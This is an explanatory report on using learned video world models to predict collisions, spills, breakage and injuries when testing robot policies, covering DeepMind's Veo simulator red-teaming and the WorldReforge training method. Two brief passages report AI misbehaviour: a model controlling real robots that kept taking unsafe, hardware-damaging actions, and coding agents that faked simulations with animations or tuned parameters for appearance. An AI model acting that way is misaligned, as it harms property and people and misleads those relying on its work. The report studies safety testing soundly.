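# Predicting collisions, breakage, spills and injuries with learned world models

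## Why damage is hard for a world model to learn

In robotics, a world model is a learned model that predicts what a robot's sensors will show next, given what they show now and the actions the robot is about to take. The sensors are usually cameras, so the prediction is usually video, such as a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it. Since about 2025, research groups have used world models to test policies, which are the programs, usually neural networks, that choose a robot's actions from its observations. Testing a policy on hardware is slow because every trial ties up a robot and somebody has to reset the scene and watch. Testing in generated video is also safer, because a policy that smashes a glass there does no real damage.

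Testing for damage in a world model is only useful if a generated glass breaks when the real one would have. World models learn mostly from recordings in which nothing broke or spilled and nobody was hurt, and it is far from clear that they can generate events that rarely appear in their training data.

### How a policy runs inside a video model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, define a world model by its function. It has to predict how the scene changes, and it has to do so under the robot's intervention, so that a push and a grasp from the same starting picture can lead to different futures. A policy alone does not qualify, because it turns observations into actions without predicting anything. Nor does a program that only scores how well a task went. Engineers call the dependence on the robot's commands action conditioning. Guo, Shi and colleagues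 (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, write it like this:

$$o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+H} \sim W(\,\cdot \mid o_t, A_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $W$ is the world model, and $A_t$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ commands that the policy issues at once. The tilde means the model samples one future from a distribution, so two runs with the same observation and commands can end differently.

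Training needs video and commands that line up in time. Guo and colleagues started with Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and added a small network that feeds in the arm's commands. They then continued training on DROID, a collection of 95,599 robot recordings from 564 scenes. Each training step uses part of a recording, keeping the past frames and the commands but adding random noise to the future frames. The network predicts the clean future frames, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded frames. When generating video, the model starts from noise alone and removes it in repeated steps, which makes it a diffusion model.

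That training objective weights a crack in a cup only by the pixels it covers, because it has no term for cups, contact or harm. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about contact generally. Contact fills a small part of each frame, so an error averaged over the whole picture gives it little weight.

With a trained model, a test goes as follows.

1. The tester gives the policy an opening picture, often a snapshot from a real robot, and an instruction.
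2. The policy returns an action chunk. In Ctrl-World this is 15 commands, about one second of movement.
3. The world model generates the frames that should follow, in this case for three cameras at once.
4. The last generated frame goes back to the policy as though a camera had taken it, and the policy chooses its next chunk. Ctrl-World can keep this up for more than 20 seconds before the scene loses coherence.
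5. A judge watches the finished video and marks success or failure. Guo and colleagues used people. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, gave sampled frames to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes images with text and answers in text).

One run of this kind is called a rollout, as is a run on a real robot or in a conventional simulator. The test is closed-loop because the policy reacts to what the model has just generated, so an error affects the steps that follow. If the model leaves a cup standing when it should have toppled, the policy reacts to the standing cup, and the rest of the rollout departs from what would have happened in reality.

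Quevedo and colleagues found that their model ranked policies correctly, but underrated actions like those in its training data and overrated out-of-distribution actions, those unlike its training data. These errors may be tolerable when ranking policies, but overrating unfamiliar actions is a problem for safety because accidents often begin with an unusual movement.

### Why physics simulators do not settle the matter

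A hand-built simulator computes motion from equations and can simulate a falling cup any number of times. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind built a video simulator instead, and gives three reasons in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). First, a hand-built simulator needs a digital version of every object, such as a laptop or a knife, which someone has to make or find. Second, soft objects and people are hard to simulate accurately. Third, it can take experts months to make the simulated images look enough like what the robot's cameras see. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds that physics engines simplify physical laws to reduce computation, which makes them less accurate for non-rigid objects.

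Damage involves the phenomena that take the most computation to simulate. *SceneSmith* (2026), a system that generates furnished rooms for robot simulators, leaves out fluids, deformable objects and breakable objects, partly because simulating them stably and efficiently remains difficult. *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (2025) reports that most robot-learning simulators that can bend soft material cannot fracture it. The usual method represents an object as a mesh of small cells, which the program must rebuild along every new break.

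*SceneAgent* (2026) shows ceramic jars shattering after a fall. Every jar has the same tensile strength, 6 megapascals, and the same fracture energy, 14 joules per square metre. The developers assumed these values because a scan of a jar cannot reveal them. A safety test is supposed to find out whether a given jar survives a given fall, but here the result depends on the assumed values.

The labour needed to build a simulator is becoming a weaker argument for learned world models. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI coding agents build 25 simulations, including one of wine pouring from a bottle that holds 93,750 liquid particles and one of a welding cell in which steel melts and solidifies. They compared how fast the simulated bottle empties with measurements of a real one. When left unsupervised, the agents used animations in place of missing mechanics or tuned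 parameters until the motion looked right, so other agents audited each simulation in three rounds. Each scene still takes a good deal of work, but no longer years of expert labour.

### What the recordings leave out

World models for robots learn chiefly from demonstration data, which are recordings of a robot doing tasks, usually with a person steering and usually with a good result. Operators try not to spill things, and when they do, someone may fix the equipment to prevent another spill. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026) describes a task in which tomatoes fell off a plate carried by a robot that operators were steering. The developers had the steering software patched for the carrying phase, with the stated aim of getting more successful recordings in the next round of collection. The patch was sensible engineering, but it also removes spills from the data.

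Filtering often removes recordings of the accidents that operators fail to avoid. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), where scripted experts perform tasks in simulation, the software keeps a recording only if it earns a full score and the robot's arms never touch themselves or each other. Otherwise, it discards the attempt and collects another, so even a harmless bump between two simulated arms never reaches the training set. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) finds that developers across the field frequently discard failures and near-failures or label them only coarsely.

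The missing data does exist, at least for failed tasks, but it is rarely released as a labelled collection. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) trained seven policies on 50 demonstrations per task, all successful by design, then ran the policies 3,118 times on real arms. They failed in 73% of those runs. Every benchmark of this kind produces many failures, but none of the eight real-world benchmarks the paper compares had released its runs in labelled form. DROID is a partial exception, with about 19,000 recordings of failed attempts and 76,000 of successful ones. Guo and colleagues call its failures crucial to their model.

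Some events are too dangerous to stage for training data. The DeepMind team points out that just setting up certain hazards, such as plastic on a hot stove or broken glass on the floor, can endanger the robot and the people near it. Laboratories also will not deliberately injure volunteers to record what happens. Researchers can instead generate failures in a conventional simulator and train on those, as *ProWorld* (2026) does for policy mistakes, but the world model then learns the simulator's errors in modeling liquids and breakage.

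Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, and its operators drop or spill something once in 500 attempts. That makes 200 events. If someone deletes nine in ten of those recordings, 20 remain. In 15 of these, the object is a soft toy or an empty plastic cup and is undamaged. That leaves five recordings from which the model must learn how full glasses, eggs and crockery spill or break. If the model trains on one-second clips and the harm itself lasts a second, only five clips in about two million show it. These figures are invented, and real ones will vary between laboratories, perhaps by a lot, but they would have to differ enormously before damage became common.

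### Failing a task and breaking something

Task failure means that the robot does not complete its task. A damaging event is a physical outcome that harms an object, the robot or a person. Either can happen without the other. For example, a robot may put a mug in the rack as instructed but break a wine glass by sweeping it off the counter on the way. It may also fail to pick up the mug because its gripper closes on empty air, which damages nothing.

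Most of what people call failure data records whether the robot failed at its task, but not whether it damaged anything. In the collection that Selvaraj and colleagues released, an operator marked each run as a clean success, a success with a poor finish, or a failure. In one task, the robot had to clip a cable, and all 270 recordings of policies attempting it are labeled failures. Nobody can tell from those labels whether the cable or the clip was damaged. The researchers mention among the limitations that some objects wore down during collection, but this gradual damage has no label.

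*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting success but differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a full mug and an empty one take the same grasp and go on the same shelf, but only the full one spills when tilted. A model trained only to predict success can drop the water level from its latent state (the compressed description of the scene it uses to make predictions). Its predictions of success won't get worse, but it will no longer have the information it needs to predict a spill.

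### What a safety test needs

One requirement for a world model used in safety testing is that it predicts a damaging event when the actions would cause one. Its recall is the share of real damaging events that it predicts, and missing one is the obvious way for a test to go wrong.

A world model must also avoid predicting damage when the actions do not cause it. This requirement is easy to neglect, since a model that predicts disaster everywhere has perfect recall. In *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a retrained model came close to that extreme on one set of simulated household tasks. It gave a passing score to only 2.5% of the action sequences that had really failed, but it also gave a failing score to 99.4% of those that had succeeded. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it accepted, was 49%, about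 the same as random guessing. These were task failures, but the same calculation applies to damage such as broken plates.

Severity can also be hard to judge from video. In a small frame, an arm that brushes a table edge can look much like one that strikes it hard enough to bend a joint. A developer would want to treat the two very differently, so a collision flag alone is not enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating a violation in simulation as an observed injury.

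Finally, a model has to produce events at a rate related to the real one, because one broken glass in 20 runs and one in 20,000 call for different decisions. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested this for two broad kinds of task failure, choosing the wrong thing to do and doing the right thing badly. Across seven world models, the predicted frequencies were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Two runs of the reference simulator differed by only about 6 points, so chance explains little of the error. The paper also compared pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a small change, such as turning a bottle, sharply altered a policy's success rate. The world model understated the size of that effect in 400 of 420 comparisons. An error of 16 points is a problem when failures are common, but for an event that happens once in a thousand runs, it is far larger than the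 rate being measured.

### Can a model generate what it has hardly seen?

A generative model draws its videos from a learned distribution. Let $q$ be the probability that the distribution gives to a damaging event, for a particular scene and particular actions. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent rollouts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

which is roughly $nq$ when $nq$ is small. With $q$ at one in a million and a thousand rollouts, the chance is about 0.1%. Suppose that the real probability is one in a hundred. A thousand trials on hardware would then have produced about ten accidents, while the thousand videos almost certainly contain none. The tester sees a clean record and cannot tell whether the policy is safe or the model is simply unable to depict the accident.

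Rarity in the training data does not by itself make $q$ small. Spills are rare in recordings because people seldom tip full cups. If every recording of a tipped cup shows a spill, a model could learn that tipping leads to spilling and predict a spill with near certainty whenever the commands would tip the cup. The prediction depends on whether the data include outcomes for this action in this kind of scene, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues stress. Adding a million recordings of careful pouring would not provide any outcomes for tipping a full cup.

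Xu and colleagues show that a world model can fit its training data equally well whether or not it responds to actions. Suppose that for every situation $x$ the data contain only one action, $\pi(x)$, the one a careful operator took. For any predictor $f(x, a)$ that uses both the situation and the action, there is a second predictor, $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$, that always assumes the careful action. The two give the same answer on every recorded example, so training error gives no reason to prefer the one that responds to actions. The proof shows only that ignoring actions is possible, and a real network may still learn the effect of a clumsy movement from similar scenes where somebody made one.

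Their experiment on a physical arm suggests that a world model adapted to a scene using only successful demonstrations often fails to predict failure. They gave the model 71 action sequences that had failed at moving a cup when run on the arm. In 65 cases, the predicted outcome was closer to success than to failure, by a measure that compares compressed versions of the images. This measure somewhat overstates the model's errors. In a separate check on 15 failing sequences, it counted 13 of the predicted videos as successes, while human raters counted 8. Even 8 wrong predictions out of 15 is a poor result for a model meant to catch accidents.

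The best counterargument is that robot recordings are only the last stage of a world model's training. Video generators first train on enormous quantities of web video, which does contain dropped phones, kitchen mishaps and car crashes. Quevedo and colleagues note that there are many tasks and policies but only one physical world, with one set of laws. A glass that falls off a table in a home video obeys the same mechanics as one that a robot knocks off. On this view, the model can learn how glass breaks from web video, and it needs the robot data only to connect the arm's commands to that knowledge.

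This argument has some merit, and it is why anyone expects a video model to show an accident that its robot recordings lack, but there are several obstacles. The DeepMind team notes that the pretraining data for its video model was filtered "to remove unsafe content". A filter aimed at gore or violence could easily remove footage of people getting hurt but keep footage of smashed crockery. Web clips also lack robot commands, so a model must still learn from some other source which motions cause which breakages. The early evidence is discouraging too. Zhao and colleagues tested five pretrained models largely on fumbled grasps, and the best of them predicted the object's motion with an error only 10.4% lower than that of a still picture.

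Even if training on web video enables a model to generate accidents, it gives no particular reason to expect the model to generate them when the robot's commands would cause one, or at roughly the right rate. Researchers could test part of this by keeping every collision out of a model's robot data, giving it commands that drive the arm into something, and checking what video it generates.

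## A robot hand meets a human hand: red teaming in Google DeepMind's video simulator

In December 2025 the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind ran a related test in which a policy chose the commands. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes how the team edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace, let the policy act on those pictures inside a video model, and searched the resulting videos for unsafe behaviour. In one video the instruction is "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touches a person's hand.

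Red teaming is a deliberate search for situations in which a system behaves unsafely. It can be expensive on real hardware. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports trials in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled real robots. The researchers stopped the trials because the model kept taking unsafe actions. Some of these damaged the hardware, but nobody was hurt.

### From robot poses to four camera views

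The DeepMind simulator is built on Veo 2, a text-to-video generator from 2024. Veo 2 is a diffusion model that removes noise from a compressed version of the video, then expands the result into frames. The team trained it further on a large collection of robot recordings, conditioning it on future robot poses. The poses largely determine where the arms go, and the model has to predict everything else, such as whether a banana rises with the gripper or stays on the table.

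The robot is an ALOHA 2, a pair of arms at a table, with one camera above, one at the side and one on each wrist. Its policy uses all four views. If the model generated them separately, a cup could stand upright in one view and lie on its side in another, so the team tiles the four views into a single frame and has the model generate them together.

To add a hazard, someone describes the change in words, and an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, alters the overhead picture. A second fine-tuned version of Veo 2 uses the edited picture to generate matching views for the other three cameras. The policy and the world model then take turns for eight seconds. The policy's only information about an added knife comes from generated pixels, so if a wrist view shows the blade at the wrong angle, the policy will respond to that angle.

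### Ordinary tasks first

The team checked the simulator mainly on task success. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight checkpoints (saved versions of a policy) on five tasks, and people marked each trial as a success or a failure. The simulator's ranking of the checkpoints was similar to the ranking from the real trials, but its success rates were lower.

The team also edited ordinary scenes by adding coloured cloths, soft toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the strongest checkpoint, called Policy A, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. With so few kinds of change, that correlation could be partly due to chance. The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it moved towards a banana, a more familiar object.

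This is decent evidence that the simulator can compare policies. It is weaker evidence about hazards, since the added objects were things like plush penguins and a teacup, and none of these comparisons involved a hand or a blade. The low success rates can also distort a safety test in either direction. A robot that fumbles only in the video may knock over something that the real robot would have carried safely. It may also fail before it reaches the dangerous step, such as closing a laptop on a pair of scissors, and the test would then miss the hazard.

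### Scenes where the policy decides the outcome

The team wanted scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. Some instructions are dangerous whatever the policy does, such as the team's example of a request to pour bleach over an electronic device. A separate program can refuse that request based on its wording and the first image, so there is no need to run the policy.

Google DeepMind generated pairs of a picture and a request, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, as a critic to filter them. The critic kept a pair only if the scene contained something unsafe to handle, the safe action depended on both the picture and the request, and the policy had a chance to make a mistake. For example, a request for "the bottle" might not specify which of several bottles to take, or a request to put something on the counter might allow a spot too close to the edge. Other scenes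 required the policy to grasp a knife by the handle or keep a cup upright, or had a person within reach.

The red block scene is an example of the last kind. Nothing in the request is dangerous, and a careful person would go around the hand or wait for it to move. Policy A moved its gripper towards the block and made contact with the hand.

In the other scene the team describes in detail, a pair of scissors lies on an open laptop and the robot is asked to close the laptop. Policy A closed the lid without moving the scissors. A tester who scored only task success would count this as a good run, since the robot did what it was asked to do.

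The team then staged both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A policy's response to an edited picture can therefore carry over to a physical table, even in scenes unlike the ordinary tasks.

### The motion and the damage

Neither video shows damage. In the first, a gripper touches a hand, and the team is careful to report only contact, not injury. Whether the contact would hurt depends on how hard and fast the gripper presses, the shape of the metal, and whether the fingers are trapped against the table. Safety standards set limits for force and pressure on different parts of the body, but cameras don't measure either. A real person might also pull the hand away.

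The broken screen is also something people inferred. The team reasonably writes that closing the lid is "potentially breaking the laptop's screen", but the lid might instead stop on the scissors and do no harm. To predict which would happen, the model would need at least the force of the arm and the strength of the glass, which are not among its inputs.

So the simulator predicted unsafe behaviour, and people predicted its physical consequences. The first task is much easier for a world model trained on few accidents. Up to the moment of contact, both videos show ordinary robot motion, with an arm reaching for a block in one and lowering a lid in the other. The danger comes from the commands the policy chose, and the world model only has to keep the video realistic enough for the policy to choose as it would in reality. This probably explains how the test could work. The team does not state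 whether its robot recordings include collisions or contact with people, and the policy learned from expert demonstrations, but the world model did not need examples of crushed fingers to show a gripper moving towards a hand.

The same reasoning suggests that such a test will fail when the outcome depends on what happens after contact. If the gripper brushes a wine glass near the edge of the table, the model must show the glass tipping, rolling, falling and shattering, with no robot pose to guide it. The team says that contact is a weak point of its simulator, particularly with small objects. In one of its examples, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. Errors like this make it hard to trust the model's prediction of whether the glass would fall.

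Knowing what the robot does is enough for many decisions. A developer who sees the robot close a laptop on scissors will want to fix the policy whether or not the screen would have cracked. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous instructions, takes this approach on a real arm. The researchers replaced each danger with a harmless stand-in, such as a power strip disconnected from the mains, a soft mannequin for a baby, or an unlit cigarette. An experimenter then recorded whether the robot completed the hazardous act, carried out part of it, started the movement and stalled, or did not engage at all.

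This scale records how far the robot went, which is more informative than a single mark for safe or unsafe, but it does not measure harm. A fork in a dead power strip gives nobody a shock, so the reader has to infer what would happen with a live one. That inference is much more reliable than the one about the laptop, because almost any metal fork in a live socket is dangerous, while a touch on the hand can be anything from a nuisance to a fracture. The more the harm depends on amounts, such as force, heat or height, the less a tester can learn about it from a correct prediction of behaviour.

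### Misses and false alarms

The DeepMind team does not report how many hazardous scenes it generated, how many of the videos showed unsafe behaviour, or how many of those it tried to reproduce, so readers cannot calculate a false alarm rate. Calculating recall would also require real trials of scenes in which the video looked safe, and the team describes none.

Reproducing the finds cannot fill this gap, however many of them hold up. Suppose that a team ran 200 hazardous scenes and that the policy would really behave unsafely in 40 of them. If the simulator showed unsafe behaviour in ten of those 40 and in no other scene, then every find would reproduce with props and the simulator would look flawless. Its recall would be 25%. (These numbers are invented; the real recall could be far better or far worse.)

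A team could find out with fairly modest resources by building a set of scenes with harmless stand-ins, running all of them on the real robot and in the video model, and counting how often the two agree. The set would have to include the scenes that looked safe in the video. *HazardArena* shows that the hardware side is feasible, with 100 real trials for each combination of model, training condition and instruction. The test would give the two error rates but not the frequency of accidents in use, because the critic selects scenes for being hazardous, regardless of how common they are.

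The eight-second videos are long enough to show a grab, but a cup that the robot leaves near the edge of a table may not fall until someone bumps the table a minute later. The DeepMind team hopes to generate videos that stay consistent for a minute or more in future work. People also scored the videos, which limits how many scenes a team can check. The DeepMind team plans to have a vision-language model do the scoring. An automatic judge of hazards would need its own test for misses, since a brief touch on a hand may appear in only a few frames from one camera.

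### Predicting trouble from a single picture

Ten months earlier, a group including some of the same researchers tried a method that needs less computation and generates no video. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to find which changes in a robot's surroundings would make a policy fail. Their system, RoboART, edits the first image of an episode and then measures how unusual the edited image is for the policy.

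It works like this. The group takes ordinary opening pictures and uses an image generator, Imagen 3, to add one change to each, such as red lighting or a person standing close to the table. The generator makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all. Next, the policy's own network turns each edited picture into a list of numbers, and the program computes the average distance $s(o)$ from the edited picture $o$ to the most similar ordinary pictures. If $s(o)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the picture counts as an anomaly. For a change $f$, with $S_f$ the set of edited pictures, the predicted success rate is

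$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f, \qquad \alpha_f = \frac{|\{o \in S_f : s(o) > \tau\}|}{|S_f|}$$

The policies succeeded about 65% of the time under ordinary conditions, so the group set the threshold $\tau$ to mark about 35% of unedited pictures as anomalies. If an edit raises that share to 90%, RoboART predicts that success will fall to 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 real grasping trials, covering two policies and twelve changes. The average error was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. They considered both errors roughly within the noise of estimating a success rate from about 20 trials. That noise alone would produce an average error of about 0.09 at most, so their explanation seems right for 0.10, but the 0.19 probably includes some prediction mistakes. The predictions were still useful. When the group collected extra demonstrations under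 the three conditions that RoboART predicted would be worst for one of the policies, that policy's success in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven.

RoboART, however, predicts only success rates, which don't show whether a policy is safe around people. Raising or lowering the table cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close to the table made hardly any difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the person would matter much less than the table. But a policy that keeps grasping at its usual rate beside a person may be working safely around them, or it may be ignoring them and swinging its arm past their face.

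The video simulator improves on this by running the whole episode, so a tester can see where the arm goes and what it touches. Both methods also fail to respond to changes that the cameras do not show, a weakness that Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. If someone swaps a light object for a heavy one that looks the same, the opening picture does not change.

### Work since December 2025

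Google DeepMind's later announcements emphasize a supervising model more than tests in generated video. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for the reasoning model that directs the robot's policy. It measures whether that model refuses unsafe calls to the policy, correctly judges whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the new reasoning model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. Parada describes no trials in a video simulator as part of this safety work.

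A reliable stop of that kind might have prevented the contact in the red block scene. It would not protect the laptop, because nobody is in danger in that scene. Its reliability is also still uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes the company's stopping feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Paired trials in video and on hardware could show how often such a stop comes too late.

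The closest extension of the idea is in driving, where Waymo (2026), an Alphabet company like Google DeepMind, built a world model on DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate camera and lidar data for dangerous road events, including a wrong-way vehicle. A driving simulator can be useful without getting the crash right, because a car usually has to avoid contact altogether. A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so its simulator has to predict whether a touch will do damage.

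Google DeepMind also has newer versions of both the simulator and the policy from the 2025 experiment. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents an interactive world model with "advanced physics, natural human motion", and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a policy model with improved safety. Some of the faults in the Veo videos, such as objects that appear from nowhere, may well be rarer in a current model. But a better generator could also make a wrong prediction harder to spot, because a glass that should have fallen would look entirely real still standing.

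## Missed grasps: do models show the object being pushed, tipped or dropped?

A generated video can look real and still be wrong about where the object went. Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model check simulated test clips generated by Cosmos3 Edge, a world model from NVIDIA, and it found no visible defects in 99.67% of them. Yet on the same clips, Cosmos3 Edge predicted the object's motion only 10.4% better than a still picture would. Both results can hold because the vision-language model's instructions allow it to count a smooth video as normal even if nothing moves.

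The clips show a robot arm trying to grasp an object, often badly. A gripper that arrives a centimetre off target or closes too early can push the object, tip it over or let it slip. This is usually harmless, but near the edge of a table, a small push can send a glass to the floor. To predict the breakage, a world model must first predict the push correctly.

### Five models against a still picture

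Zhao and colleagues ran the grasps in a physics simulator, which records every object's exact position. They gave each world model the opening picture and the arm's recorded motion, and the model generated the next 16 frames, a little over a second, from the views of one camera on the wrist and two beside the arm. A tracking program followed up to ten points on the object and ten on the gripper through the generated video. The error is the average distance, in pixels, between each point's tracked position and its position in the simulator.

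The baseline repeats the first frame, so every point stays where it began. The test used 1,200 clips, 622 of which had a failure-related label.

| Predictor | Object error (pixels) | Gripper error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Still picture | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 9.54 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 9.63 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.42 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 5.87 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 8.63 | 6.32 |

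DreamDojo and LingBot-VA did slightly worse than the still picture. Cosmos3 Nano cut the gripper error by 38% but the object error by only 3%. This makes sense because the model receives the arm's motion as an input but must predict the object's motion.

Even the models' small advantage on objects may overstate how well they predict object motion. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so a stationary object still shifts in its view, and a model can beat the still picture by predicting the camera's motion correctly. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the clips by how far the object really moved, Cosmos3 Nano beat the still picture in the third with the least movement (6.23 pixels against 7.73) but was 16% worse in the third with the most. The high-movement third can include objects the robot lifted successfully as well as objects it knocked away.

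The objects also moved little, less than 14 millimetres in two thirds of the clips, so this is mainly a test of nudges and tilts. Passing it doesn't show that a model can correctly predict a glass rolling off a table and falling, though a model that fails it is unlikely to do so.

Another part of the test used 100 pairs of runs that start from the same picture and continue with different actions. In one pair, a marker slips out of the gripper in the first run and rises with it in the second. For each pair, Zhao and colleagues subtracted one predicted video from the other and compared the result with the difference between the two real recordings. Cosmos3 Nano had a larger error than a baseline that always predicts no difference. Safety testers need this comparison to find out which actions do damage.

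### Why training hardly counts the object

Accidents are rare in robot recordings and contact fills little of each frame, so a fumbled object has almost no effect on training.

Suppose a model works on compressed video with 340 cells per frame, and a cup covers seven of them. The model predicts every cell perfectly except those seven, where the squared error is 1 each. An ordinary training loss averages over the whole frame, so the cup adds 7/340, or about 0.02. A squared error of 0.021 in each of the other 333 cells, perhaps from slightly wrong lighting on the table, would add the same amount. If only one training clip in a hundred shows a fumble, the misplaced cup adds about 0.0002 to the average loss over the whole dataset. These numbers are invented, but they show why training can greatly reduce the loss without teaching the model where a fumbled cup goes.

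More recordings of the same kind don't help much, because they add examples of lighting and tabletops at the same rate as examples of cups. A developer can instead make fumbles common in the training data, or change the loss to give the object more weight. Zhao and colleagues did both in a method called WorldReforge.

### Simulated fumbles and two extra training signals

The data come from the simulator, where a motion planner produces a working grasp for each object. A program then alters the grasp and records what happens. The dataset has 62,125 trajectories with 96 objects. The program shifted the hand off target in 51,964 of them, turned the hand in 5,720, and closed the gripper at the wrong time in 4,356. The gripper still took hold of the object in many of the altered grasps, and 13,577 trajectories have failure-related labels.

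The simulator also supplies labels that a camera cannot, and such records could also label hazards for a safety monitor. It registers contact when the force between finger and object stays above 0.05 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-gram coin, for three observations in a row. It records whether the object slid, turned or tilted. It counts a drop when the object separates from the gripper supporting it and then moves downwards. None of the labels indicates how serious the harm was, and the force threshold is so low that gentle and violent contact get the same label.

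One of the two extra training signals makes the object's surroundings count. The simulator knows the object's position in every frame, so the program can draw a box around it in the two side views and turn the box into a mask $M$. The mask is 1 inside the box, 0 outside, and in between for cells that the edge cuts through. With $e_{t,p}$ as the squared error at time $t$ and place $p$, the added loss is

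$$L_{\text{region}} = \frac{\sum_{t,p} M_{t,p}\, e_{t,p}}{\sum_{t,p} M_{t,p}}$$

In the cup example, the ordinary loss was about 0.02. Because $L_{\text{region}}$ is divided by the size of the mask, its value is 1 if the mask covers exactly the cup's seven cells, however small the cup is in the frame.

The other signal trains the model to follow points on the object's surface. The program picks up to 16 points that the wrist camera can see in the first frame. For each one, it takes the network's internal description of that spot and compares it with the descriptions of all places in a later frame. It averages those places, giving more weight to the better matches, and the result is the network's estimate $\hat p_{it}$ of where point $i$ has gone by time $t$. The simulator gives the true position $p_{it}$. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss is

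$$L_{\text{track}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i,t} \lVert \hat p_{it} - p_{it} \rVert^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of visible points, counted over all frames, and positions are fractions of the picture's width and height. If the network loses track of a cup's rim as the cup tips, this loss goes up, even if the picture as a whole looks fine.

Training adds both terms to the ordinary loss and phases them in over the early steps. They add no computation when the finished model generates video, because only training uses the mask and the points.

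The tracking signal relies on objects being rigid. The simulator moves all the points on a cup together, so each keeps its place relative to the others. This works when the cup is pushed, tilts or falls. A shattered cup or spilled water has no single position to track, so the method would need a different kind of supervision for much of the damage that a safety tester cares about.

### How much the training helped

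Zhao and colleagues trained Cosmos3 Nano further on 25,600 short segments from the dataset, 45% of them failure-related. Its object error fell by 28.2%, from 9.07 to 6.51 pixels. On the pairs of runs with different actions, the error in the predicted difference fell by 43.3%, and the model now did clearly better than a predictor that always predicts no difference.

Most of this improvement came from the data. Training on the new trajectories with the ordinary loss reduced the object error by 24.9%, and adding the two extra signals reduced the remaining error by another 4.4%. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the simulator's exact point positions with positions estimated from the video by a tracking program. The object error was 6.87 pixels, compared with 6.59 with the exact positions and 6.84 with no tracking signal. This suggests that the tracking signal would be hard to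 use with ordinary real recordings, where the exact positions are unknown.

On nine objects that were absent from the added training, the error fell by 35.0%, compared with 24% on familiar objects. The drop was larger mostly because the model started out worse on the unfamiliar objects (9.86 pixels against 8.65), and it ended at about the same level on both. The improvement on unfamiliar objects is still good evidence that the model learned more than how 87 particular objects move.

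The object error fell by 21% on failure-related clips, which matter most to a safety tester, and by 37% on the others. The hardest case was a failed attempt in which the gripper had at least partly closed. There the error fell only from 12.05 to 10.00 pixels, and even the lower figure is above the still picture's average error over all clips.

Training on failures also made predictions for held objects less accurate. In a separate comparison with smaller training sets, a model trained only on successful holding had an error of 7.09 pixels on held objects. The error rose to 7.59 pixels when failed contacts replaced half of that data. It is unclear from pixel error alone whether the model had begun to show firmly held objects slipping, which would be a false alarm in a safety test.

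The method did not work for every model. LingBot-VA improved about as much as Cosmos3 Nano, but DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, well above the error for the still picture. Its gripper error fell and its videos looked much cleaner, so a developer who checked only the arm and the picture quality would have thought the training had worked.

The evidence from real video is weaker. The group recorded 300 failed attempts by a physical arm with ten kinds of object, including fruit, drinks containers, plush toys and markers. On 100 test clips from these recordings, WorldReforge raised Cosmos3 Nano's peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely the pixels match, by 0.68 decibels, which cuts squared pixel error by about 14%. The gain was 1.04 decibels on clips from DROID (about 21% less error) and 3.86 decibels on the simulated clips (about 59% less).

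Like the ordinary training loss, the measure averages over the whole frame, so a more accurate arm or background would raise it even if the predicted strawberry stayed where it was. Zhao and colleagues show real-world examples in which the model predicts the object's motion more accurately, but they measured object motion only in simulation. They also did not count drops separately, so the number that the model missed or predicted wrongly is unknown.

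### Real objects lag behind the arm

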